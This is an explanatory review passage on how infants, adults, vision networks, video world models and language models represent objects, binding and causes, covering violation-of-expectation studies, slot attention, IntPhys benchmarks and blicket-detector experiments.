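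The effect of surprise on looking time seems modest. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 experiments on 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months. It measured surprise as the extra time infants spent looking at the unexpected event compared with the expected one, and novelty as the extra time they spent looking at the expected event compared with the end of habituation. Surprise added 2.1 seconds (0.29 standard deviations) and novelty added 1.7 seconds (0.24 standard deviations). The two effects appear to be distinct, because different factors predicted them. Habituating infants fully, instead of showing them a fixed number of trials, increased only the novelty effect, while only the surprise effect shrank with age.

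This is good evidence that the method measures something besides visual novelty. It does not show that the rotating-screen result in particular is sound, because Kunin and colleagues pooled experiments about objects with experiments about agents. One of their two checks also suggested that some weak or negative results had gone unpublished, in which case their estimate of 0.29 is too high. In *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, a review that openly takes the method's side, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) point out that researchers now use many measures besides total looking time.

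Large replications would help resolve the argument with Bogartz and colleagues, which depends on when infants prefer familiar things to new ones. *ManyBabies 5* describes a study across many laboratories designed to find this out. Such projects can overturn well-known results. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories retested the finding that babies prefer a character who helps another up a hill, and only 49% of the babies chose the helper.

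### Babies who look but do not reach

Five-month-olds don't lift a cloth to get a hidden toy, even if they know it is there. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman thought this was probably because babies of this age cannot yet perform one action in order to make another possible. They doubted that babies simply forget the toy, since those in their experiment must have remembered the box for at least three seconds. Spelke (1998) notes in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* that babies too young to search under a cloth will reach for an object after the lights go out, when there is nothing to remove. A follower of Piaget could reply that these babies are only continuing a reach they had already begun.

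In 1997 Yuko Munakata and colleagues tested whether babies fail to retrieve hidden objects because they have trouble combining actions. They taught seven-month-olds to get a distant toy by pulling a towel or pressing a button, and then placed the toy behind a clear or an opaque screen. The babies retrieved the toy more often when they could see it. Both cases required the same actions, so trouble combining them can't explain the difference.

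Munakata and colleagues suggested that a baby's representation of a hidden object starts out weak and grows stronger with experience, and that a weak representation may be enough to affect looking but not to guide a reach. They built a small neural network that learned to predict its visual input as a barrier passed in front of a ball. With training, its activations distinguished more and more clearly between a hidden ball and no ball, though the researchers had not programmed in a principle of continuity. An output for looking could use this information before an output for reaching could. The model shows that gradual learning can produce the pattern seen in babies, but it is weaker evidence that babies develop this way, because the researchers gave the reaching output a later start or a slower rate of learning.

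On either explanation, young babies can do less with their representation of a hidden object than adults can. If we judge representations by how much they can be reused, a baby's is more like the thermostat's strip than an adult's is.

### Counting what is behind the screen

A system that represents objects must also tell one from another. Karen Wynn tested this in *Addition and subtraction by human infants* (1992). Five-month-olds saw a doll on a small stage. A screen came up to hide it, and the babies watched a hand put a second doll behind it. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was only one doll. In another version, the hand took away one of two dolls behind the screen, and the babies looked longer if there were still two. Wynn took this as evidence of arithmetic, but the babies may only have tracked each doll and noticed that one was missing or should have been gone.

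Babies can also use the paths of objects to tell how many there are. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds two screens with a gap between them. An object came out from behind one screen and went back, and then an identical-looking one came out from behind the other, but nothing crossed the gap. By the continuity principle there must be two objects, and babies looked longer when removing the screens revealed only one. The babies showed no sign of using smoothness of motion in the same way.

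When objects move behind a single wide screen, their path doesn't reveal how many there are. In 1996 Fei Xu and Susan Carey had a toy duck appear from one side of such a screen and a shoe from the other, never both at once. An adult would expect two objects, because a duck does not turn into a shoe. Xu and Carey then removed the screen to show either one object or two. Ten-month-olds looked no longer at one object than at two, while 12-month-olds looked longer at one. The younger babies had watched the duck and shoe appear for longer than other babies watched two matching shoes, which shows that they had noticed the difference. Xu and Carey concluded that babies first count objects by where they are and how they move, and only start to use kinds such as "duck" and "shoe" around their first birthday.

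Baillargeon and colleagues (2012) disagree. They argue that younger babies often realise there are two objects behind the screen, but fail to relate that knowledge to what they see once the screen is gone. In their account, babies start out expecting objects to persist, then learn which properties to track for each type of event. Babies notice at about 3.5 months when an object is too tall to be hidden behind something, but they don't notice when it is too tall for a container until about 7.5 months, or for a tube until about 14.5 months. Experimenters have sped up this learning by showing babies suitable contrasts.

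Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, question whether these experiments show that babies represent objects at all, since the babies might be responding only to features. Wynn's dolls are hard to explain this way because they looked alike. A feature-based account has to count location as a feature and also explain why two locations mean two dolls.

### Object files and tracking in adults

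Adults also tell objects apart by their paths. In 1992 Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system opens an "object file" for each thing a person attends to, a temporary record of the object's properties that stays with it as it moves. In their experiments, letters appeared briefly inside shapes on a screen. The letters vanished, the shapes moved, and a letter appeared in one of them. People named this letter faster if it had first appeared in the same shape than if it had first appeared in a different one. They had seen the letter before in both cases, so the speed-up must come from linking the letter to a particular moving shape.

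Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm measured in 1988 how many objects people can follow at once. In their task, called multiple object tracking, a screen fills with identical shapes and a few flash to mark them as targets. All the shapes then move at random, and at the end the viewer has to pick out the targets. Because the shapes look the same, the viewer can only succeed by following the targets continuously. People can usually follow about four. Even when objects have features that could tell them apart, infants and adults rely more on the objects' paths than on those features over short periods, according to *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*.

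Infants seem able to keep track of only about three objects at once. *Crossing the Boundary* (2025) describes experiments in which babies of 10 to 12 months watched an adult put crackers into two containers and then crawled to one of them. They chose the larger number when it was two or three crackers against one, but chose at random when it was four against two or even four against one. If they were estimating amounts, four against one should have been easier than three against one. The failure makes more sense if babies open a mental file for each cracker and lose track of the whole set when they run out of files.

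Object files also depend on cohesion. *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge* (Scholl, 2024) reviews experiments in which adults had trouble tracking things that poured from place to place like a substance instead of moving as units. Even a single object splitting in two disrupted its file. That result led researchers to repeat the cracker test with a cracker that broke in two as babies watched, and the babies could no longer keep track of the quantity.

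Splitting causes a logical problem. *Swapping or Dropping?* describes an object A followed by two objects, C and D, each close enough to A to count as its continuation. If A is the same object as both C and D, then C and D must be the same object, but they are in different places. The visual system has to either drop one of the matches or use a kind of sameness that breaks the ordinary rules.

### Sand piles and swarms

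A sand pile has an edge, takes up space and stays put under a cloth, but it doesn't hold together. In an experiment by Gavin Huntley-Fenner, Susan Carey and Andrea Solimando, eight-month-olds could keep count of solid objects shaped like piles of sand, but not of real sand poured behind a screen. *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence* reports that babies learn early that a liquid can get through a barrier that stops a solid, so they do have expectations about substances like these. But they seem to lack a way of treating a portion of such a substance as one thing to be counted.

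A swarm of bees contains too many objects to track individually. In the 2024 précis, Spelke describes recordings of brain activity in adults and infants looking at sets of dots. The response grew as the number of dots rose from one to three, which suggests that people attended to each dot separately. It did not grow between eight and 24 dots, though it was sensitive to changes in number from one display to the next. People apparently represent a large set as a single group with an approximate size. A swarm breaks cohesion, because its bees can scatter and regroup, and contact, because they move together without touching. It would therefore not count as one object, just as dust floating about a room is not one material body for Spelke, but people would presumably still represent it as one group.

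So a person's model of the world needs ways to represent stuff and groups as well as objects. How a person represents the same things can also change. For example, a person represents three bees as three objects, but as part of a group once the rest of the swarm arrives.

### Innate, learned or seen?

Spelke calls the early understanding of objects "core knowledge" and counts it as one of at least six innate systems, with others for places, number and agents. She now compares it to the physics engine of a video game, the program that works out how every object moves from one moment to the next. If the comparison is right, babies are born with a world model.

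She argued in 1994 that the ability to pick out objects is innate, because children need it to learn about objects. To learn that unsupported things fall, for example, a child must already see that the thing that lost its support is the thing that fell. Babies also respond to continuity before they respond to gravity, even though they see gravity's effects constantly and continuity is hard to observe, since things leave view with every movement of the eyes. Munakata's network is a partial answer to this argument, because it became sensitive to hidden objects just by predicting its next input. Its world was much simpler than a baby's, but it shows that learning can start from prediction without a built-in principle of continuity.

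Tests on newborns have given mixed results. In a repeat of the rod experiment, newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces behind the block. Two-month-olds had no preference, but they saw a complete rod when the experimenters made its motion easier to detect. The younger babies may therefore have trouble seeing the motion, not joining the visible parts into one object. According to Spelke's 2024 précis, newborns also saw a complete rod when it moved in rapid flashes, a type of motion that an evolutionarily old part of the brain handles.

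Human babies have always had some visual experience before anyone tests them. But chicks can walk and see well soon after hatching, so experimenters can control nearly everything they have seen. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara kept newly hatched chicks for two days with a single hanging triangle and nothing that could hide any part of it. Chicks imprint on such an object and stay close to it as they would to a hen. The experimenters then offered them a triangle whose middle was hidden behind a bar and one whose middle was missing. The chicks preferred the partly hidden triangle, although they had never seen one thing hide another.

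In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Justin Wood and colleagues raised chicks in a virtual world where objects teleported from place to place while out of view. After thousands of these events, the chicks still searched as if hidden objects stayed where they had gone, as did chicks raised in a normal world. If chicks learned from what they saw that hidden objects stay put, these chicks should have learned the opposite. This is strong evidence that at least one species does not have to learn that objects persist. The result makes the same more plausible for humans, whose visual systems share many basic mechanisms with those of other vertebrates, but doesn't prove it.

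Scholl suggests instead that core knowledge of objects may be part of mid-level vision, the automatic processing that turns patterns of light into surfaces and objects. A baby would then expect a ball to persist because the baby sees it as persisting, without inferring that it does. Parallels between infants and adults support this, especially the trouble both have when objects split. Spelke once thought that representations of objects came from reasoning, but she now places core knowledge between perception and belief, partly because it outlasts what a baby sees at any moment. Scholl replies that object files in adults last for at least eight seconds without visual input. A harder problem for Scholl is that the words adults use for objects can affect how infants track them, because mid-level vision seems to be largely unaffected by language. Whether the knowledge is innate remains open,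 since a visual system can be inborn or shaped by experience.

People can set these principles aside when they have reason to. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* (2025) reports that after seeing a few on-screen events that broke solidity, continuity or contact, adults and children aged four to six could suspend that principle when predicting new events. Unlike the chicks, they were answering questions about what would happen on a screen, and even the four-year-olds may have seen stranger events on screens before. They could have changed their answers without changing how their eyes followed the ball.

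## Whether trained networks represent objects

To represent a red ball and a blue cup, a neural network has to record which colour goes with which object. This is called the binding problem, a term Christoph von der Malsburg introduced to neuroscience in 1981.

A visual system with a separate detector for each combination of features, such as "red ball", would need ten thousand detectors to cover ten colours and a thousand kinds of thing, and a second red ball would set off the same detector as the first. Brains instead bind features together. According to *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025), people with Balint's syndrome, which results from brain damage, still perceive features but fail to bind them.

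Binding is one of three requirements for representing objects, along with individuation and persistence.

### Slot attention

One approach is to build binding into the network. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) gave a network a fixed number of slots, each a vector with room for roughly one object. Storing a ball's colour, shape and position in the same slot records that they belong together. Any slot can hold any object, much like the object files that Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs proposed for human vision.

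An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small region. The slots start out as random vectors. The slot attention module then repeats three steps, usually three times:

1. It scores how well each region i matches each slot j, using Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ)·q(sⱼ)/√D. Here xᵢ is the region's vector, sⱼ is the slot's, and k and q are learned linear maps into a common space of D dimensions.
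2. A softmax turns each region's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).
3. Each slot takes an average of the regions' features, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.

The softmax runs over the slots, so they compete for each region. Suppose a region on the ball scores 2 with one slot and 0 with each of two others. The first slot gets 79% of the region and the others get about 11% each. The update makes the first slot more like the ball, so its score in the next round might be 4, which would raise its share to 96%. In ordinary attention the softmax runs over the regions instead, so every slot could take the same region and leave other regions out.

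The training pictures have no outlines or labels. A decoder redraws the picture from each slot separately and combines the results, and training reduces the difference between the combined picture and the original. Each slot can hold only limited information, so it probably helps to fill it with regions that are easy to describe together. In simple pictures, those regions usually make up an object.

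Locatello and colleagues compared the network's grouping of pixels with the true objects, on a scale where random grouping scores 0% and perfect grouping 100%. Slot attention scored 98.8% on computer-made pictures of up to six simple solids, while a version with an ordinary network in place of the slot attention module scored 60.4%. Slot attention scored 98.5% in greyscale, so it was not just sorting by colour. With extra slots, it also separated the objects in pictures of up to ten solids, despite training on at most six.

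Networks have more trouble with harder pictures. In one of five training runs on a set of coloured blocks, the network divided the pictures into stripes. Locatello and colleagues expected difficulties with complicated backgrounds and textures. *Learning 3D object-centric representation through prediction* (2024) reports that slot attention tends to group scattered patches of background into one object if they have a similar colour or pattern. The method in that paper learns from moving scenes by predicting how the pixels of each object will shift, so a wrong grouping leads to a large error. Babies seem to rely on a similar cue, since Kellman and Spelke found that babies treated the two ends of a half-hidden rod as one object only when the ends moved together.

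Researchers also have to choose the number of slots. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) proposes ways to measure whether a model splits objects or merges them as that number varies. The original module works on single images, so it provides binding and individuation but not persistence.

### Grouping without slots

Large networks may learn to group the parts of an object without slots. Many vision networks are now vision transformers, which cut a picture into small square patches and compute a vector for each one. In every layer, attention can update each patch's vector with information from the others, but no part of the network is reserved for representing individual objects.

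Li and colleagues tested whether the vectors still encode which patches belong together. They trained probes on DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures to give consistent outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Their best probe computes the probability that two patches belong to the same object as σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b), where x and y are the patches' vectors, the probe learns W₁, W₂ and b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, so it can detect whether they match, which a weighted sum of the features cannot do. It classified 90.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 72.6% for labelling every pair "different".

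The result depends on how the network was trained. The same kind of probe reached only 76.3% in MAE, a network that learned by filling in missing parts of pictures.

Li and colleagues tested individuation with a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe could distinguish the two identical cars. In later layers it increasingly grouped all the cars together, as if the network had kept the category but lost information about which car was which.

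Li and colleagues also edited the activations. Shuffling the probe-readable part of each vector across patches lowered the network's score for outlining individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%, and supplying the correct grouping instead raised it to 37.0%. This is some evidence that the information is useful to later processing. But the edit works as intended only if the probe cleanly separates grouping from other features, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that grouping causes good performance on other tasks.

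In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026), the grouping looks less like a representation of whole objects. The probability P that a probe joins two patches of the same object falls with the distance d between them, roughly as

P = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

where λ sets how quickly it falls and c is a floor that it never goes below. For patches on the smallest objects, the probe correctly answered "same" 97.5% of the time, but for the largest objects only 61.6%. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds. Singal concludes that the networks group nearby patches and, more weakly, patches from the same kind of thing. Individuation is therefore weakest for objects that look alike, such as the two dolls that Wynn's five-month-olds kept apart.

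### Are slots obsolete?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that researchers no longer need slots to separate objects, because segmentation models, which outline the things in a picture, do it better. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot method's outlines overlapped with the true ones by 29.9% on average. Segment Anything, a segmentation model, scored 69.7% without training on such scenes. A program can then cut out each object and encode it separately, which helped to classify objects against misleading backgrounds. The program still has to pick the right outline, and in some tests Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct answer to pick it.

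Segmentation models learn from images in which the objects are already outlined, whereas slot methods have to find objects without those outlines. The comparison therefore shows which tool to use, but not how a system could learn to identify objects without such training data.

Slots also do poorly as the visual input to a language model. A vision-language model feeds the output of a vision network into a language model, which answers questions about the picture. *Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compares such models built with either slots or ordinary patch vectors. With one language model, patch vectors from DINOv2 scored 65.5% at locating an object from a description, while the best slot method built on the same network scored 43.9%. Raising the number of slots from seven to 144 did not close the general gap in question answering.

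One of their experiments helps to explain why. They kept the regions a slot method had found, but replaced the contents of each slot with the average of the original patch vectors in its region. This raised the score on a broad test of visual questions from 1,436 to 1,614. So the grouping was useful, but encoding each group as a slot had lost information.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports better results for slots, which helped with the harder tests on unfamiliar combinations of properties, mainly when the network that used them was small. With a larger network, the advantage of one slot method over patch vectors on those tests shrank to between 0 and 0.4 percentage points. Slots seem to make information about objects easier to extract, and a large enough network can often extract it without them.

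### Video models and impossible events

Testing whether a network represents an object that has gone out of sight requires more than a still picture, so researchers borrowed the violation-of-expectation test from infant psychology. They show a network a possible and an impossible video and compare its "surprise" at each, usually measured as its error in predicting what comes next.

In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind tested a network called PLATO on videos of possible and impossible events. It received masks that marked out the objects in each video, compressed each object into its own code, and predicted how the codes would change. Its prediction error was higher for impossible events, and this difference depended on having separate codes for the objects. But PLATO did not have to find the objects itself, because the masks had already mostly separated them.

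Meta's V-JEPA learns from ordinary video without object masks. Its encoder turns video into a compressed description, and during training its predictor fills in the description of a hidden portion of the video. In the test, the predictor fills in the description of the next few frames, and surprise is the distance between that prediction and the encoder's description of the actual frames.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, reported that V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs from the IntPhys benchmark, where chance is 50%. It scored 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks. A network that predicted pixels and two multimodal language models did little better than untrained networks. On a private part of IntPhys, V-JEPA matched or beat people recruited online on every property tested,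 and both V-JEPA and the people did worse when the impossible event happened behind an object.

A smaller version of V-JEPA scored about 86% on IntPhys for object permanence and for continuity, while untrained networks scored about 51%. On another benchmark, it did no better than untrained networks at detecting violations of solidity or physically impossible collisions. The model showed signs of representing persisting objects, but little sign of representing how they affect each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that its training videos may contain too few collisions, and that its clips of three or four seconds limit its memory.

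A version trained on only 128 hours of different videos still scored above 70% on each property. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. That fits the results from Munakata's small network, but it does not settle how babies come to understand physics. Wood's chicks evidently expected hidden objects to stay where they were without having learned this from what they saw.

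### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that either is clear or has a brick on it, and the ball either rolls straight on or changes course. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear, and changing course is possible only when the brick is there. To tell which versions are possible, a system has to relate the ball's motion to the presence of the brick, because neither is enough by itself.

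The models did much worse, as these results from Bordes and colleagues show:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

The models' scores are their best results over several runs and settings, while the human score comes from a majority vote among three people. V-JEPA's near-perfect score on the first benchmark evidently depended on that benchmark's simple scenes.

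By 2026 the scores of individual networks had not risen much. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on a network's activations to tell possible videos from impossible ones, and the probes scored between roughly 55% and 68% on each property in IntPhys 2. *GEOPHYS* (2026) reports 93.3%, but for an ensemble that combines measurements from several networks, each best at a different property. Combining networks this way is a promising method for detecting impossible videos, but it does not show that any one network represents objects as people do.

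### What does the prediction error measure?

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, question whether prediction error measures physical surprise. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. At the height of the platform, the ball either stopped, which is impossible over the gap, or kept falling, which is impossible through the platform.

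V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both over the gap and on the platform. It therefore gave the right answer over the gap but the wrong one on the platform, where a ball that passed through solid matter produced less error than one that landed. When Hristov and colleagues set a fixed error threshold for calling a video impossible, the classifications were right about 81% of the time over the gap and 27% on the platform. Bogartz and colleagues had worried that babies' looking times might reflect how something moved and not whether the movement was possible, and this was true of V-JEPA 2's error on these videos.

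Oddly, replacing a clip with a single repeated frame tended to raise the error, and changing the colours throughout a clip lowered it. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that the error of a smaller world model rose when objects teleported, but Hristov and colleagues found that colour changes also raise the error of models like this one. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes a stricter test that checks whether the error rises at the place and time of the violation.

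A network with a poor surprise score may still encode the relevant information. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2's activations distinguished possible from impossible videos in IntPhys 2 with a modest 57.9% accuracy, while the same kind of probe on a pixel-predicting network scored 49.2%. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports probe accuracy of up to 70.1% on the original IntPhys. Removing two or three directions from the activations reduced that accuracy almost to chance, so the information the probe relied on lies in only a few directions.

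Video generators are harder to test this way because they mainly produce videos, not judgements about them. In early 2025, Garrido and colleagues noted that evidence from generated videos pointed to an incomplete understanding of physics. In December 2026, Science and Technology Daily still described judgements of whether a generated video looks right as subjective. It also cited a survey of 102 public benchmarks for world models, robots and related systems, which found the field fragmented. Probes give a partial answer. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, three generators' activations distinguished possible from impossible videos about as well as those of networks designed to analyse video. However, a generator could contain this information without using it to generate the next frame.

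### Who lives where

Language models face the binding problem in text. After reading "Alice lives in Shanghai. Bob lives in Paris", a model has to keep track of who lives in which city. General knowledge does not help, since either person could live in either city.

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that language models do this with something like matching tags, which they called binding IDs. As Li and colleagues summarise the work, the model adds a vector to the activations for "Alice" and a corresponding one to those for "Shanghai". In simplified form, the activations for a city are

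h = f + b

where f encodes which city it is and b encodes which person it goes with. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the city whose tag corresponds to hers.

Researchers can test this by swapping the tags. If b₁ is the tag on Shanghai and b₂ the tag on Paris, they add b₂ − b₁ to the activations for Shanghai and b₁ − b₂ to those for Paris. This leaves the text and each city's own features unchanged, but the model now answers as if Alice lived in Paris and Bob in Shanghai, which shows that it uses the tags to answer.

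The tags also behave like points in a space. Mixtures of two tags still work as tags, and the model has trouble distinguishing tags that are close together. Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui later traced binding to a few directions in a model's activation space that mainly encode the order in which the text mentions things. Moving the activations along these directions made the model attach a different property to an entity.

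By the same three standards, the edits establish binding. They also suggest individuation, since a tag marks an item by its place in the text rather than by what it is. Persistence is easier for a language model than for a baby, because activations from earlier words stay available as long as the text fits in the model's input.

Vision-language models seem to use location in a similar way. Dey and colleagues describe work by Rim Assouel and others in which the language model's middle layers compute the relevant object's position, and later layers use that position to retrieve the object's features. In Dey and colleagues' own models, activations in layers 21 to 24 correlated with the object's position at about 0.25 when the input was patch vectors and at less than 0.13 when it was slots.

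Clutter easily disturbs this process. Dey and colleagues blacked out everything in a picture except the objects that a question mentioned. This raised Qwen-2.5-VL's accuracy from 78.7% to 81.9% on questions about whether an object was present. They then tested whether the clutter interfered in the vision network or in the language model. When the language model received the object's vectors from the original picture and the background's vectors from the blacked-out one, accuracy rose to 81.5%, nearly the whole gain. When the sources were swapped, it rose only to 79.1%. Most of the interference therefore arose in the language model, and better vision alone would not have removed it. Both models in this experiment were well behind the best of 2026.

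### Mugs without steam

The newest models still make mistakes of this kind, though less often. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. To get the answer, four, a model has to separate the mugs and match each wisp of steam to the right one. Models from several companies got it wrong.

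The best five models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. People averaged 90.8% on the 136 questions they were given, even excluding those that fewer than three in four people could answer. The models scored lower when tested for consistency. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model got all four right on four tries each. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, managed this for 92.4% of groups, and the top five averaged 85.8%.

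About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. More than half of the counting errors were off by one or wrong in a single element, as if the model had merged two objects or missed one. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were involved in 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined. In most of these cases, the model failed to individuate objects or locate them correctly. Single pictures and written puzzles provide little evidence about whether a model keeps track of an object as it moves out of view.

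The test exaggerates the weakness because it includes only questions that at least one model from earlier in 2026 answered wrongly. But across all the candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while the models did the opposite. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about what is visible in pictures, also found that models were consistently weak on tasks that people find easy.

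Extra reasoning does little to correct these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and procedural questions but by only 3.1 on vision questions. If a model has already merged two mugs in its activations, reasoning about them in words probably cannot separate them.

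## How people represent causes

Ball's experiment left open whether babies who infer that two objects touched behind a screen also think that one made the other move. There is good evidence that people come to represent causes both by seeing one thing make another happen, much as they see colour and shape, and by working out what causes what from a pattern of events. As *The effect of perceptual history on the interpretation of causality* recounts, the philosopher David Hume held that people only infer causes, while the psychologist Albert Michotte argued in the 1940s that they also see them.

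### Seeing a launch

In Michotte's best-known display, a black square slides up to a stationary red square and stops on contact. The red square immediately moves off in the same direction at the same speed. The squares are only shapes and don't really collide, but viewers see the black square knock the red one away. Michotte called this the launching effect. If the black square keeps moving after contact and the two travel together, viewers see it push or carry the red one.

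Michotte often tested only himself and two colleagues, and did no statistical analysis. White (2025), in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, repeated 14 of the experiments with 50 students in each. The impression of launching weakened with wider gaps between the squares and strengthened with speed, as Michotte had reported, but the results for a delay between contact and movement differed from his. In an earlier study that White describes, ratings also depended on which displays people had already seen. People gave high causal ratings to displays with gaps and delays until they had seen a proper launch, and lower ratings afterwards.

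High ratings alone don't show that people see causes, because they might see only moving squares and then judge that one pushed the other. But some effects of launching displays are hard to explain as judgements. When experimenters showed flickering noise to one eye and a display to the other, people became aware of the display sooner if it was a launch. People also adapt to launches, and the adaptation is specific to the part of the retina where the launches fell. *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction* found that it is also specific to the direction of motion. A conscious inference that one square pushed the other should not depend on retinal position or direction of motion.

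The impression misrepresents the physics of the collision. Colliding objects exert equal forces on each other, so the red square stops the black one as much as the black one moves the red. Viewers see only the black square exerting force on the red one, so the impression has a single direction, like an arrow in a causal graph.

Michotte thought that this kind of perception develops very early, but he had no data from children, as Saxe and Carey (2006) note in *The Perception of Causality in Infancy*. Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble provided some in 1987. They showed six-month-olds a film in which a red brick hit a green one, which moved off at once. Other babies saw a film in which the green brick moved only after a pause. Once the babies had lost interest, the experimenters played the films backwards. This reversed the direction of motion and the order in which the bricks moved in both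 films, but it swapped the pusher and the pushed only in the first. Interest recovered more in the babies who saw the first film reversed, which suggests that they had registered which brick did the pushing.

According to *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons*, even newborns pay more attention to launches than to some similar displays, though they may simply prefer continuous movement.

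A baby or adult who sees one object launch another does not necessarily have a causal model of the event. A visual routine that responds to contact followed promptly by motion could produce the impression of causation without being able to predict what a heavier brick would do. Many causes, such as a drug that cures a headache, also can't be seen at work.

### Working out which block is the blicket

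Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the "blicket detector" in 2000 to study how children infer causes they cannot see. The machine lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on top of it. Children can't tell from a block's appearance whether it is a blicket.

In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Sobel and others with three- and four-year-olds. The children twice saw blocks A and B set off the machine together, then saw A set it off alone. They nearly always called A a blicket and often said that B was not one. This effect is called backwards blocking because the later evidence about A changes the children's judgment about B.

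Griffiths and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule. The learner lists the possibilities, gives each a starting probability, removes those that the evidence rules out, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose each block has a 0.3 chance of being a blicket, independently of the other, and the machine goes off if and only if at least one blicket is on it.

| Which blocks are blickets | At the start | After A and B together set it off | After A alone sets it off |
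|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Only B | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| **Chance that B is a blicket** | **0.30** | **0.59** | **0.30** |

The joint test rules out "neither", leaving possibilities with a total prior probability of 0.51. Those in which B is a blicket make up 0.30 of this total, so B's chance of being a blicket rises to 0.30/0.51, or about 0.59. When A sets off the machine alone, "only B" is also ruled out, and B's chance falls to 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A is now certain to be a blicket, and that is enough to explain the joint test, so the joint test no longer gives any evidence about B.

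Simple association does not predict this. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard theory of associative learning, each trial changes the strength of every block present by

r × (outcome − total strength of the blocks present)

where r is the learning rate and the outcome is 1 if the machine goes off and 0 if not. With r = 0.2 and strengths that start at zero, two joint trials bring A and B to 0.32 each. The trial with A alone raises A to about 0.46. B stays at 0.32, because the model changes only the blocks that are present.

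The children also saw two new blocks, C and D, set off the machine together twice, and then saw C fail to set it off alone. The model gives D a strength of 0.32 as well, but the children tended to say that D was a blicket and B was not. They were right about D, since something must have set off the machine and it wasn't C.

Later associative models can weaken the link between a block and the machine even when the block is absent, so backwards blocking alone does not rule out association. Sobel and colleagues therefore varied how common blickets were. Some children first saw two blocks out of 12 set off the machine, and others saw ten out of 12. All then saw the same events with A and B. Four-year-olds were unlikely to call B a blicket when blickets were rare and likely to when they were common. This matches the Bayesian account, which predicts that the probability of B being a blicket should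 return to one in six when blickets are rare and five in six when they are common.

A defender of association could give each block a starting strength that reflects how common blickets are. Griffiths and colleagues reply that this single number would then have to represent both how common blickets are and how reliably they work. The average success rate is 10% whether every block works 10% of the time or 10% of blocks work every time. But after one success, the block has only a 10% chance of working again in the first case, while in the second it will work every time.

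Griffiths and colleagues took finer measurements by asking 60 students to rate how likely pencils were to contain "super lead". The proportion of pencils that students had seen set off a detector ranged from one in six to five in six. The Bayesian model used that proportion as its starting probability and had no other adjustable number. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, compared with 0.325 for a measure of causal strength that ignored the proportion.

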